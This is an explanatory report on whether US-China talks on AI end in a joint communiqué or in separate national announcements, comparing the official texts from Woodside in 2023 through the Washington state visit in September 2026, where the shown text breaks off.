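# What decides whether US-China AI talks end in a joint communiqué or in separate national announcements

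## The forms an outcome can take, and how to tell them apart

The United States and China have talked about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping took up the subject themselves in 2026. After such talks, the two governments can announce the outcome in one agreed text, called a joint communiqué or joint statement, or each can publish its own. On AI, they have nearly always published separate texts, sometimes in almost the same words. The form affects how sure anyone relying on the result can be that both sides promised the same thing, and how awkward it would be for either side to back out.

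### From one shared text to no common words

An outcome document is any text in which a government sets out what a meeting achieved. These documents take several forms, which can usefully be ordered by how much wording the two governments share.

The joint communiqué, at one end of the range, is a single text that both governments have agreed to and issue in both names. Each side has accepted every sentence, including those it would have left out of a statement of its own.

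When each government publishes its own text, the results are separate announcements. The kind closest to a communiqué is a pair of matching announcements, whose key sentences are so similar that officials appear to have agreed on them beforehand. Outsiders have to infer this because they see only the two texts, not the negotiation. For example, both governments announced a dialogue on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported the American version in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese version is in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

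A readout is one government's summary of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved. Its wording can be looser than that of a negotiated text. After the September visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). China's own list of eight results includes the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no such promise.

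A fact sheet is a list of results that one government publishes, usually to show its public what it gained. Readouts and fact sheets are kinds of document, while "matching" describes how two documents relate. Two governments' fact sheets can therefore match on one point and differ on the next, so readers have to compare them sentence by sentence.

Parallel national measures, at the far end, are steps that each government takes at home on the same problem, with or without an understanding between them. Two countries might each order their AI companies to report serious accidents without having discussed it. Such measures require no shared wording, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether they reflect a quiet understanding or a coincidence.

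### Five questions to ask of any meeting

Placing a meeting on this scale requires the official texts from both capitals. The White House publishes the American fact sheets, while Xinhua carries the official Chinese lists and Wang Yi explains them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also give accounts from their economic and trade talks, which included AI in 2026. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote of a "political and diplomatic channel" that works with the authorization of the two presidents. Officials from more than one channel may describe the same understanding, and their accounts may differ.

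With the texts in hand, five questions do most of the work.

1. Is there one document or two? The grammar is a poor guide. In its summary of Trump's visit to Beijing in 2017, the White House began sentences with "Both sides", although one government wrote and issued it. China's list of September 2026 likewise opens with "The two sides agree". The thing to look for is the same text, under both names, from both governments.

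2. Do the key sentences agree? Verbs, dates and the names of things deserve the closest reading. Even a shared word may carry a meaning that only one side has published. The first item on China's September list is a relationship built on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Wang went on to explain that respect includes respect for territorial integrity and for the other side's "core interests and major concerns".

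3. Did the governments issue their texts together? Simultaneous release is good evidence of prior arrangement. A gap of some hours is weaker evidence, because whoever publishes second can borrow from the first text or quietly depart from it. The fact sheet on the September visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), went up at 03:29 UTC on 26 September. The bulletin Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed about six hours later, if its time stamp is in Beijing time.

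4. Does each text bind both sides, or does it only list the other side's promises? After the two presidents met in South Korea in 2025, the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), opened with a list of "Chinese commitments", among them halting the flow of fentanyl precursors and lifting export controls on rare earths. A list of that kind is a claim about what somebody else will do. It becomes much stronger evidence if the other government publishes the same promises as its own.

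5. Does either side deny the other's account? Open denial is easy to spot, but silence is harder to read. According to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*, the American fact sheet of May 2026 had nothing on Taiwan, although the subject reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. An omission like that shows only that one government did not want the subject in its list.

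The answers sort the forms roughly as follows. The last column is perhaps the most useful for someone judging how firm a result is.

| Form | Number of texts | Shared wording | Whose promises it contains | What a government contradicts if it backs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint communiqué | One | All of it | Usually both sides' | A text in its own name |
| Matching announcements | Two | The key sentences | Both sides', where the texts match | Its own announcement, where the texts match |
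| Readouts or fact sheets that do not match | Two, or only one | Little or none | Often mainly the other side's | Only what it published about itself |
| Parallel national measures | Each country's own laws or orders | None needed | Each side's own | Nothing, unless an understanding lies behind them |

### What each form commits a state to

Two rulings from the 1970s show that the form of an outcome, whether a joint communiqué or a separate announcement, does not settle whether it is legally binding.

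The first case arose from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over rights to the Aegean continental shelf. On 31 May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which was neither signed nor initialled. In it they stated that they had decided that the two countries' problems should be resolved peacefully by negotiation, and the continental shelf question by the International Court of Justice at The Hague. In August 1976 Greece went to the Court alone, relying partly on those words. Greece stressed that "decided" was the language of obligation. The Turkish government replied that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it.

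The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected the Turkish argument about form, because the judges knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement to send a dispute to court. To establish what the two leaders had done, the judges looked at the terms of the text and the circumstances in which the leaders drew it up, and they found against Greece. In the months before Brussels, Turkey had said that it would consider going to the Court jointly, under a special agreement that defined the issues. In the communiqué, the prime ministers brought forward a meeting of experts, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate and unconditional acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Afterwards, Greek diplomats themselves called a special agreement "necessary", and the judges found no sign that Greece had treated the communiqué as a sufficient basis for suing alone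 until it sued. They held by twelve votes to two that the Court had no jurisdiction.

A communiqué can be binding, so lawyers on both sides have reason to check its verbs. The two sides can also read the same text differently, as Greece and Turkey did.

The other ruling concerned promises that a state makes by itself. Australia and New Zealand had each sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the New Zealand case, France announced in various public statements during 1974 that it would stop atmospheric tests once that year's series was complete. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the Court called it "well recognized" that a unilateral declaration may create legal obligations, depending on whether the state intends to bind itself. The French statements met that standard, so the applicants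 already had what they had sued for, and the Court did not rule on whether the tests were legal.

A separate announcement on AI could therefore bind the government that makes it, if the government meant it to. Little of what the two governments have announced on AI seems meant that way. A promise to "exchange views" is hard to break, and a court could enforce little in a promise to establish a channel without a date or a description of how it will work. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, either. The rulings probably matter most as a guide to how careful lawyers will read a draft.

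In practice, the forms differ more as evidence of what was promised than in the obligations they create. A communiqué leaves no room for dispute about its wording. With matching announcements, someone who wants to hold a government to its promise can quote that government's own text, but must still show that the two promises formed a bargain. A readout or fact sheet commits only the government that issued it, and only to what it promised there. Parallel measures may be the most binding form inside each country, where courts and agencies enforce them, but neither government owes them to the other, and each can repeal its own.

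### What Congress gets to see

American law also requires the executive branch to report many international understandings to Congress, even when they are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) traces this duty to the early 1970s, when Congress worried that presidents were making commitments abroad without its knowledge and passed the Case-Zablocki Act. The act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of binding agreements other than treaties. A 2022 amendment extended the requirement to "qualifying non-binding instruments", and the State Department (2023) wrote the detailed rules.

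A non-binding instrument qualifies if officials reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee asks about it in writing. The Secretary of State must send the texts every month, but publication can lag. In March 2026, the newest reports on the State Department's website were for October 2025.

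*Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, contains three details that matter for AI talks. First, officials have to consider a "set of documents" as well as a single one, and when a commitment looks one-sided they have to check whether it is "truly unilateral" or part of a larger bargain, so issuing two matching announcements does not by itself avoid scrutiny. Second, texts that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials and become public within 30 days, which include the usual communiqué and the usual pair of announcements, will in most cases not go to Congress under the foreign-policy test. Third, the duty does not extend to non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The terms of the AI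 incident channel might therefore reach the committees by this route if a civilian department ran it, but might never do so if the military did.

The power to request a text has already led to disclosure. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee requested the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed. The Secretary of State had announced the arrangements, but the text was not public. The following month's report included the diplomatic notes the two governments had exchanged. A similar letter could show whether the US and China had agreed on an unpublished text before making matching announcements on AI, which is otherwise very hard for an outsider to establish.

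The rules treat a joint communiqué and separate announcements in much the same way, so governments probably don't choose separate announcements to avoid Congress.

### Why governments choose the less formal course

In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson examined why states so often avoid treaties, but his account applies to such choices more generally. He argued that a treaty stakes a country's reputation on a promise. He thought the lawyers' explanation, that treaties bind, was misleading because no court or police force enforces them. Breaking a promise does more damage to a country's reputation when the promise is more formal and public, and when a more senior person made it. On this view, a statement from a president carries more weight than the same statement from a Treasury secretary or a vice premier.

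Lipson gave four reasons why states choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to renegotiate as circumstances change, and to reach agreement quickly. The drawback is that each side can walk away more easily, which makes the agreement less reliable.

Lipson counted joint communiqués among the informal instruments, along with exchanges of notes and spoken bargains. His reasons why states choose informal instruments explain why the United States and China might prefer either a communiqué or matching announcements to a treaty. They do not directly explain the choice between a communiqué and matching announcements, so each reason has to be reconsidered for that narrower question.

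Ratification doesn't explain the choice between a joint communiqué and separate announcements, because neither normally requires it. Speed may explain some cases. For a communiqué, officials must agree on every sentence and on what to leave out, while for matching announcements they need to agree only on the sentences that matter. That difference could determine the form when a deal comes together on the last night of a visit, but it is a less convincing explanation when officials have had months to prepare.

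Flexibility matters more. Two governments can revise a communiqué only by agreeing on new words, while either can reword its own announcement whenever it likes. Lipson expected states to value this freedom most where technology changes fast and nobody knows who will gain. He contrasted such cases with arms control, where treaties with fixed terms were workable because weapons take years to build and surveillance can track them. AI is plainly a fast-moving case. But a promise to exchange views leaves little to renegotiate, so flexibility should matter more as the promises become more specific.

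That leaves visibility, which involves both secrecy and public endorsement of the other side's language. Lipson's most striking example of informality was the Cuban missile crisis, which the superpowers settled through secret exchanges. Matching announcements, by contrast, are public, and presidents may publicize them as widely as a communiqué. But a government may be willing to publish a promise without wanting to endorse the other side's wording. An example in Lipson's notes is the Basic Principles Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972 to try to set rules for superpower relations. Its vague text gave the false impression that the United States had accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence. A separate American statement could have left out the Soviet formula.

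The same concern appeared in 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A joint communiqué would have required one government to accept the other's term, or the drafters to find a third. Because the governments issued separate texts, they didn't have to settle on one term.

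Of Lipson's four reasons, the wish to avoid a visible pledge probably best explains why governments would issue two matching texts instead of a joint one, if a visible pledge means one in words that the other side helped to choose. Flexibility comes next. Lipson did not test this extension of his argument, but it implies that the two governments should find it easiest to sign together on subjects that both already call by the same name and describe the same way at home.

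## The record from 2023 to 2025: how often the two governments signed anything together

The leaders of the United States and China last issued a joint statement on their overall relationship in January 2011, and their last joint statements on single subjects date from March 2016. Separate texts were already normal when the two governments began to talk about AI in 2023, which makes the lack of an AI communiqué less surprising. None of the four main meetings on AI between 2023 and 2025 produced a joint text, though the one in Lima produced a sentence that both governments published in almost the same words.

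### Joint statements since 1972

"The World and Japan" Database, a collection of diplomatic documents at the University of Tokyo, lists US-China texts from 1972 to May 2025. On a generous count, thirteen of them are leader-level joint texts. This count excludes the communiqués that followed Henry Kissinger's visits in 1973 and 1974, and statements from ministers' meetings.

| Kind of joint text | Dates | Number |
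|---|---|---|
| The "three communiqués" on opening relations, recognition and arms sales to Taiwan | February 1972, January 1979, August 1982 | 3 |
| Later statements on the relationship as a whole | October 1997, November 2009, January 2011 | 3 |
| Statements on one subject | June 1998 (biological weapons, landmines, South Asia), November 2014 and September 2015 (climate), March 2016 (climate, nuclear security) | 7 |

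The database is selective, so thirteen is a minimum. For example, it omits the joint climate texts that envoys issued in 2021 and 2023, and the "phase one" trade agreement that Trump signed with a Chinese vice premier in January 2020. The trade agreement is the closest to an exception since 2016, but it was a formal agreement and Xi did not sign it.

The three US-China communiqués may help explain why both governments became wary of issuing more. In the 1982 communiqué, the United States said it "intends gradually to reduce its sale of arms to Taiwan", according to The Star's *The era of the 3 joint US-China communiques may be 'completely' over* (2026). While concluding the negotiations, the Reagan administration also gave Taiwan "Six Assurances" of continued support. In November 2024, Xi told Biden that the communiqués "must be observed", and Biden named them alongside the Six Assurances.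 The two governments have been able to quote agreed text at each other for more than forty years, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

The two governments turned to separate texts under President Barack Obama. In the joint statement of January 2011, reproduced in Beijing Review's *China-U.S. Joint Statement* (2011), Obama and President Hu Jintao committed to a "positive, cooperative and comprehensive" relationship. When Obama met Xi in 2014 and 2015, they issued joint texts on climate change but no general joint statement.

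*A Tale of Two Documents*, by Bonnie Glaser and Hannah Hindel for the Jamestown Foundation, examines the documents from the 2015 visit. Officials exchanged drafts before the summit and negotiated the economic and cyber passages line by line. On other strategic issues they settled for "unilateral but coordinated" statements. The Chinese document included nearly every line in the main body of the American fact sheet and added many other claims. One was that the presidents had again agreed to build a "new model" of relations between major countries, a slogan of Xi's that the White House left out.

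Glaser and Hindel concluded that the two sides' differences on strategic questions had become too large for them to agree on common language. The Obama administration had also publicly promised not to hide those differences. Their account suggests that separate texts are not always a sign of poor preparation, since some took as much bargaining as a joint statement would have.

By 2026 observers on both sides took the absence of joint statements for granted. After the Beijing summit that May, William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* that the lack of a joint statement "seems to have become the norm in recent years". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told a seminar that policy results now mattered more than whether the two sides could produce new communiqués, The Star reported.

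Trump's second administration has been willing to issue joint texts with China. In May 2025, cabinet-level tariff talks in Geneva produced a text that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) promoted as the "first joint statement on trade in many years" between the two countries.

The fairest comparison for AI is probably a joint presidential statement on a single subject. US and Chinese presidents issued seven of those between 1998 and 2016, some on matters as sensitive as biological weapons and nuclear security, so a short joint text on AI would have had precedents. But the presidents had since stopped issuing such statements on any subject, and Biden and Xi would have had to revive the practice to issue one on AI in 2023 or 2024.

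### Woodside, November 2023: the pledge that did not appear

The United States began seeking a promise about AI and nuclear weapons before the two presidents discussed the subject. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord that would stop AI programs from authorizing a nuclear strike unless a human took part in the decision, the Deccan Herald reported.

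Expectations rose sharply in the days before Biden and Xi met in California. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, a South China Morning Post report citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

There were reasons to doubt the story at the time, many of them reported in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Neither government had signaled that it would accept a binding limit on its use of AI. Matt Murray, the American ambassador to APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum whose summit Xi was in California to attend, had told reporters not to expect an "agreement" on AI. The United States had also just removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the non-binding Political Declaration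 on military AI that it had published in February 2023. Two days before the presidents met, the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained that the passage was removed so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for other countries.

The presidents met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, but made no pledge on weapons and issued no joint statement. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gave AI one sentence of its own, which said the leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the governments. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed "government talks on AI" among the things the presidents had agreed to promote, next to a working group on counternarcotics. It presented AI as a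 field for cooperation and did not mention its risks or safety.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the Chinese statement "more vague", which is fair regarding the purpose of the talks. But the two texts agreed that talks would happen.

Officials could match their wording when they wanted to. Both readouts list the same principles for the relationship in almost the same words, and their passages on climate change are nearly identical. The documents alone don't show whether the two sides failed to agree on a sentence about AI risk or did not try very hard.

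Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offers several explanations for the missing nuclear pledge. The two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. The United States had also already made the promise alone in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Repeating it with China would have conceded nothing new, which may have made the offer look less valuable in Beijing. Psychologists call a related tendency "reactive devaluation", in which people tend to think less of a proposal simply because an adversary made it. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would continue the discussion with Wang Yi.

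The nuclear weapons pledge came a year later than the South China Morning Post's story said it would, and no pledge on autonomous weapons followed at any of the later meetings up to 2025. The paper's sources may well have known what the Americans were asking for and assumed both sides would announce it. Similar leaks before future talks could contain the same mistake.

### Geneva, May 2024: two delegations, two complaints

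The talks the presidents had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House (2024) had promised only that the governments would "exchange views" on how each understood the risks of advanced AI and planned to address them.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Chinese side also included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry, which suggests that military AI was not the main subject.

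*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that each government published its own account a day after the talks. The White House (2024) wrote that the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). A Chinese Foreign Ministry department recorded on its WeChat blog a protest against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI and a call for the United Nations to lead in governing the technology. Neither account mentions the other side's complaint.

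The two governments also gave different accounts of how much they agreed on. Beijing wrote that both sides recognized AI's risks as well as its opportunities, and that both had recommitted themselves to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco. The only joint action Washington described was an exchange of perspectives, and it wrote that "the United States", not both sides, affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese government had left risk out of its Woodside readout, but this time it claimed more agreement about risk than the Americans did.

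The Geneva readouts were the weakest outcome documents of the Biden years. Geopolitechs found "very limited consensus" in the result. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the session had no significant results, but valued it as the first of its kind and wrote that the two sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work. Neither readout names those areas, so his claim is hard to check.

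### Lima, November 2024: one promise in two readouts

China still resisted the nuclear promise through most of 2024. On 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, according to The Japan Times (2024). In July China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. That autumn China also declined to endorse a text on military AI, including human control of nuclear weapons, from an international meeting in Seoul.

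Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, and both governments published the promise. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces the two official English texts in full, so readers can compare the passages part by part.

| Part of the passage | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "The two leaders" | "The two Presidents" |
| Verb | "affirmed" | "stressed" |
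| Promise | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same thirteen words |
| What comes just before | AI risks, AI safety, international cooperation, AI for good | International cooperation and AI for good, without risks or safety |
| What comes just after | A sentence on care in developing military AI | Nothing more on AI |

The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" matters less than it seems to. In the Chinese original, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, the promise is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance and has no such verb of its own. In that sentence, the two presidents hold that humans "should" keep control of the decision. The translators evidently made the clause a separate sentence and added "stressed".

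The promise itself does not mention AI in either language, and is connected to AI only by appearing in a paragraph about it. It is also narrower than what Washington had asked for earlier. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration both extended human control to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers only the decision. The older wording would plainly cover a military's use of AI to sort warning data and alert commanders to incoming missiles, but the Lima wording arguably would not. The narrower commitment required less of both militaries, which probably made it easier for Beijing to accept.

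Agreement stopped at the sentence on military AI. The White House (2024) wrote that the leaders had stressed developing such technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", but Beijing published nothing equivalent. A year earlier, Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Breaking Defense that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices for new military technologies because it regards the term as political and imprecise. The Chinese readout from Lima did use the word in another context, referring to both countries "responsibly managing" their competition. In the military context, "responsible" was also in the title of an American declaration that China had not joined.

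Most of what is public about the negotiations comes from Sullivan, who took part and had a result to defend. He wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would visibly separate China from Moscow. When reporters in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He referred them to the Chinese for China's reasons.

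The United States had kept up the pressure in the meantime. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum prohibiting the use of AI to bypass existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Diplomacy on civilian AI had also gone better than the nuclear talks. Each country had co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly, and both readouts mention this co-sponsorship. The memorandum and the resolutions may have helped, but the public record does not show that either was decisive.

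Sullivan did not explain why the promise appeared in two separate readouts. It was partly habit, since the presidents had reported their meetings separately for a decade. The two governments also could not have agreed on a general joint statement. In its readout, the United States condemned North Korea's deployment of troops against Ukraine and criticized China's support for Russia's defense industry, while China used its own to set out four "red lines" and deny that it carries out cyberattacks.

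A one-page joint statement on nuclear decisions alone would have avoided all of that, so its absence needs another explanation. One plausible reason is that Beijing didn't want to draw attention to a difference with Moscow. A document in Biden's name would have done that much more than a single clause near the end of a long Chinese readout. Timing probably mattered too. Biden had two months left in office, and when a reporter asked whether there were any assurances that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." Beijing therefore had little to gain from making a more formal commitment to Biden.

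Sullivan has twice described the result as more formal than it was. In Lima, he told reporters that the White House readout would state it "as an agreement", but the verb in the readout is "affirmed". In 2026 he called it the presidents' first substantive "joint statement" on AI and national security. The two governments issued separate announcements that matched on one promise, but no joint document.

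### Busan, October 2025: AI on one side only

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi saw "good potential" for cooperation on AI, illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The ministry attributed this view to Xi alone. It listed the economy, trade, energy and exchanges between their peoples as areas where the two presidents had agreed, but not AI.

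The American texts on the Busan meeting do not mention an AI dialogue or AI risk. *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (Trump, 2025) covers soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and Alaskan oil and gas. The fact sheet the White House published afterwards covers semiconductor trade but does not mention AI. Trump came closest to the subject when he talked to reporters on Air Force One about which chips China could buy. According to PBS News, he said that China would talk to the chipmaker Nvidia about buying its chips, though not the most advanced ones.

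Neither government repeated the Lima promise in these texts. This does not mean either had withdrawn it, and a meeting about tariffs was not the obvious place to renew it. But when a promise exists only in two readouts, a new administration can stop mentioning it without having to repudiate it.

A forecaster with only this record would have been nearly certain that the 2026 meetings would produce separate texts. Matching wording would have seemed possible on a narrow point, but only if officials had spent a long time on it beforehand. The four meetings compare as follows.

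| | Woodside | Geneva | Lima | Busan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 November 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 16 November 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| Level | Presidents | Senior officials | Presidents | Presidents |
| AI subject | Holding government talks | Risk, safety and governance | Human control of nuclear weapons; AI cooperation | Possible cooperation, in the Chinese text only |
| Shared words on AI | "government talks" | Little beyond "constructive" | The thirteen-word promise; "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | None |
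| One document or two? | Two | Two | Two | Separate texts; AI cooperation in one |
| Do the key sentences agree? | On holding talks, but not on their purpose | No | Yes on nuclear weapons, no on military AI | No |
| Issued together? | Within about a day | Both on the day after the talks | Both dated the same day | Chinese readout and Trump's statement the same day, fact sheet later |
| Do the texts bind both sides? | Both, to hold talks | Only the Chinese text has a shared commitment | Both, politically | No promise on AI |
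| Does either side deny the other's account? | No | No, but each omits the other's complaint | No, but China omits the military AI sentence | No, but the American texts omit AI cooperation |
| Form | Readouts that match in part | Readouts that do not match | Matching announcements, on one promise | Readout and fact sheet that do not match |

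## The 2026 meetings, text by text

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and their trade negotiators held a session on AI in between. None of the four meetings produced a US-China joint statement on AI. The Washington state visit in September came closest, because the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel in nearly the same words. Two months later in Shenzhen, officials gave three different accounts of what the presidents had agreed on AI.

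| | Beijing | New York | Washington | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13–15 May | Weekend of 19 September | 23–25 September | 19 November |
| Level | Presidents | Economic and trade channel | Presidents | Presidents |
| AI subject | Holding government talks | First session of those talks; an American proposal for an alert system | A dialogue and an incident channel | Safety and human control; military use, in the American account only |
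| Shared words on AI | None | Little beyond "dialogue" | Nearly the whole passage | None |
| One document or two? | Separate texts; AI only in later remarks | Separate accounts | Two | A Chinese readout and American remarks |
| Do the key sentences agree? | No American sentence to compare | On the fact of talks | Yes, except "SI" or "AI" and "by" or "in" | No |
| Issued together? | No | No | Hours apart | No, American account a day later |
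| Do the texts bind both sides? | Only the Chinese statement, to hold talks | No promise on AI | Both, to talk and to set up a channel | No text does, on AI |
| Does either side deny the other's account? | No | No | No, but China does not use "SI" | No known denial |
| Form | One side's spoken announcement | Separate accounts | Matching announcements | Readout and spoken claims that do not match |

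### Beijing, May: an answer at a press briefing

The US government issued two documents about Trump's visit to Beijing. The first, a readout on 14 May, covered market access, Chinese investment, fentanyl and Iran, according to Fox News. The second, a White House fact sheet on 17 May titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft orders, beef exports, rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's readout of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology.

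The Chinese government announced the AI result on 19 May, four days after Trump left. Answering a question at the daily briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

On the American side, the news came from Treasury Secretary Bessent. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes him as calling future talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three "most important achievements", alongside those on trade and investment. The White House fact sheet did not list AI. Its full title refers to results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and AI may have been left out simply because a plan to talk about it had no buyer or dollar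 figure. Bessent also went further than Guo, because "protocols" suggests rules and a dialogue need not produce any.

The two governments' accounts offered more to compare on other subjects. Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, found only "minor inconsistencies" between them on farm trade, tariffs and rare earths, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). One was that China had not confirmed the $17 billion a year in farm purchases that the White House announced.

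The May fact sheet contains one piece of shared language that bears on the chances of a joint text. The White House wrote that the countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi has since presented as the new definition of the whole relationship. The Obama White House left out Xi's "new model" slogan in 2015, so whether the US endorses Chinese formulas seems to depend a good deal on who is president.

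### New York, September: the first session

The dialogue met four months later, when Bessent and He Lifeng's teams took up AI in New York during the eighth round of their economic and trade talks, the weekend before Xi's state visit. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried Xinhua's account, which described the exchanges in the usual terms as candid, in-depth and constructive. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported the same day that the two countries would pursue a dialogue.

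The most informative Chinese statement came three days later from Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesperson listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, and reported "multiple points of consensus" on economic and trade issues. The spokesperson then addressed AI in a separate sentence, saying only that the two sides had held their first dialogue on it under the economic and trade mechanism, without claiming any agreement.

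In New York the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By the end of that week both presidents had approved a channel for AI incidents, though neither government repeated the national security threshold in its announcement.

Beijing announced the dialogue in May, the two sides held a session of it in New York in September, and a few days later both governments announced it again in Washington, this time as "established" and with a name and a date. A count of results should probably treat all three as one commitment.

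### Washington, September: one passage in two versions

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and Beijing followed with a list of eight results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com news report, quotes the AI passages from both, and their wording is almost identical.

| Part of the passage | White House | Chinese government |
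|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" |

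Putting one's own country first is routine. The first row is a little more interesting because the White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing treated it as something the two sides had agreed to set up. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments were counting an earlier one, presumably the one in New York.

Few other parts of the two documents match this well. On Iran, the White House reported agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while Beijing wrote that Iran should honor its own commitment not to develop one. The White House also reported that the leaders discussed North Korea and Russia, but neither country appears in the Chinese list.

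#### Did officials settle the wording beforehand?

The close match in English is weaker evidence than it looks, because a translator in Beijing could have consulted the American fact sheet while preparing the final version. Xinhua published the full list in English at 21:51 on Saturday, about ten hours after the White House released its version, if the timestamp is in Beijing time. Xinhua's earlier English reports gave the same content in looser words. Its first bulletin and *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), published at 18:50, both said the "next round" would take place in November and described a channel for "AI-related incidents".

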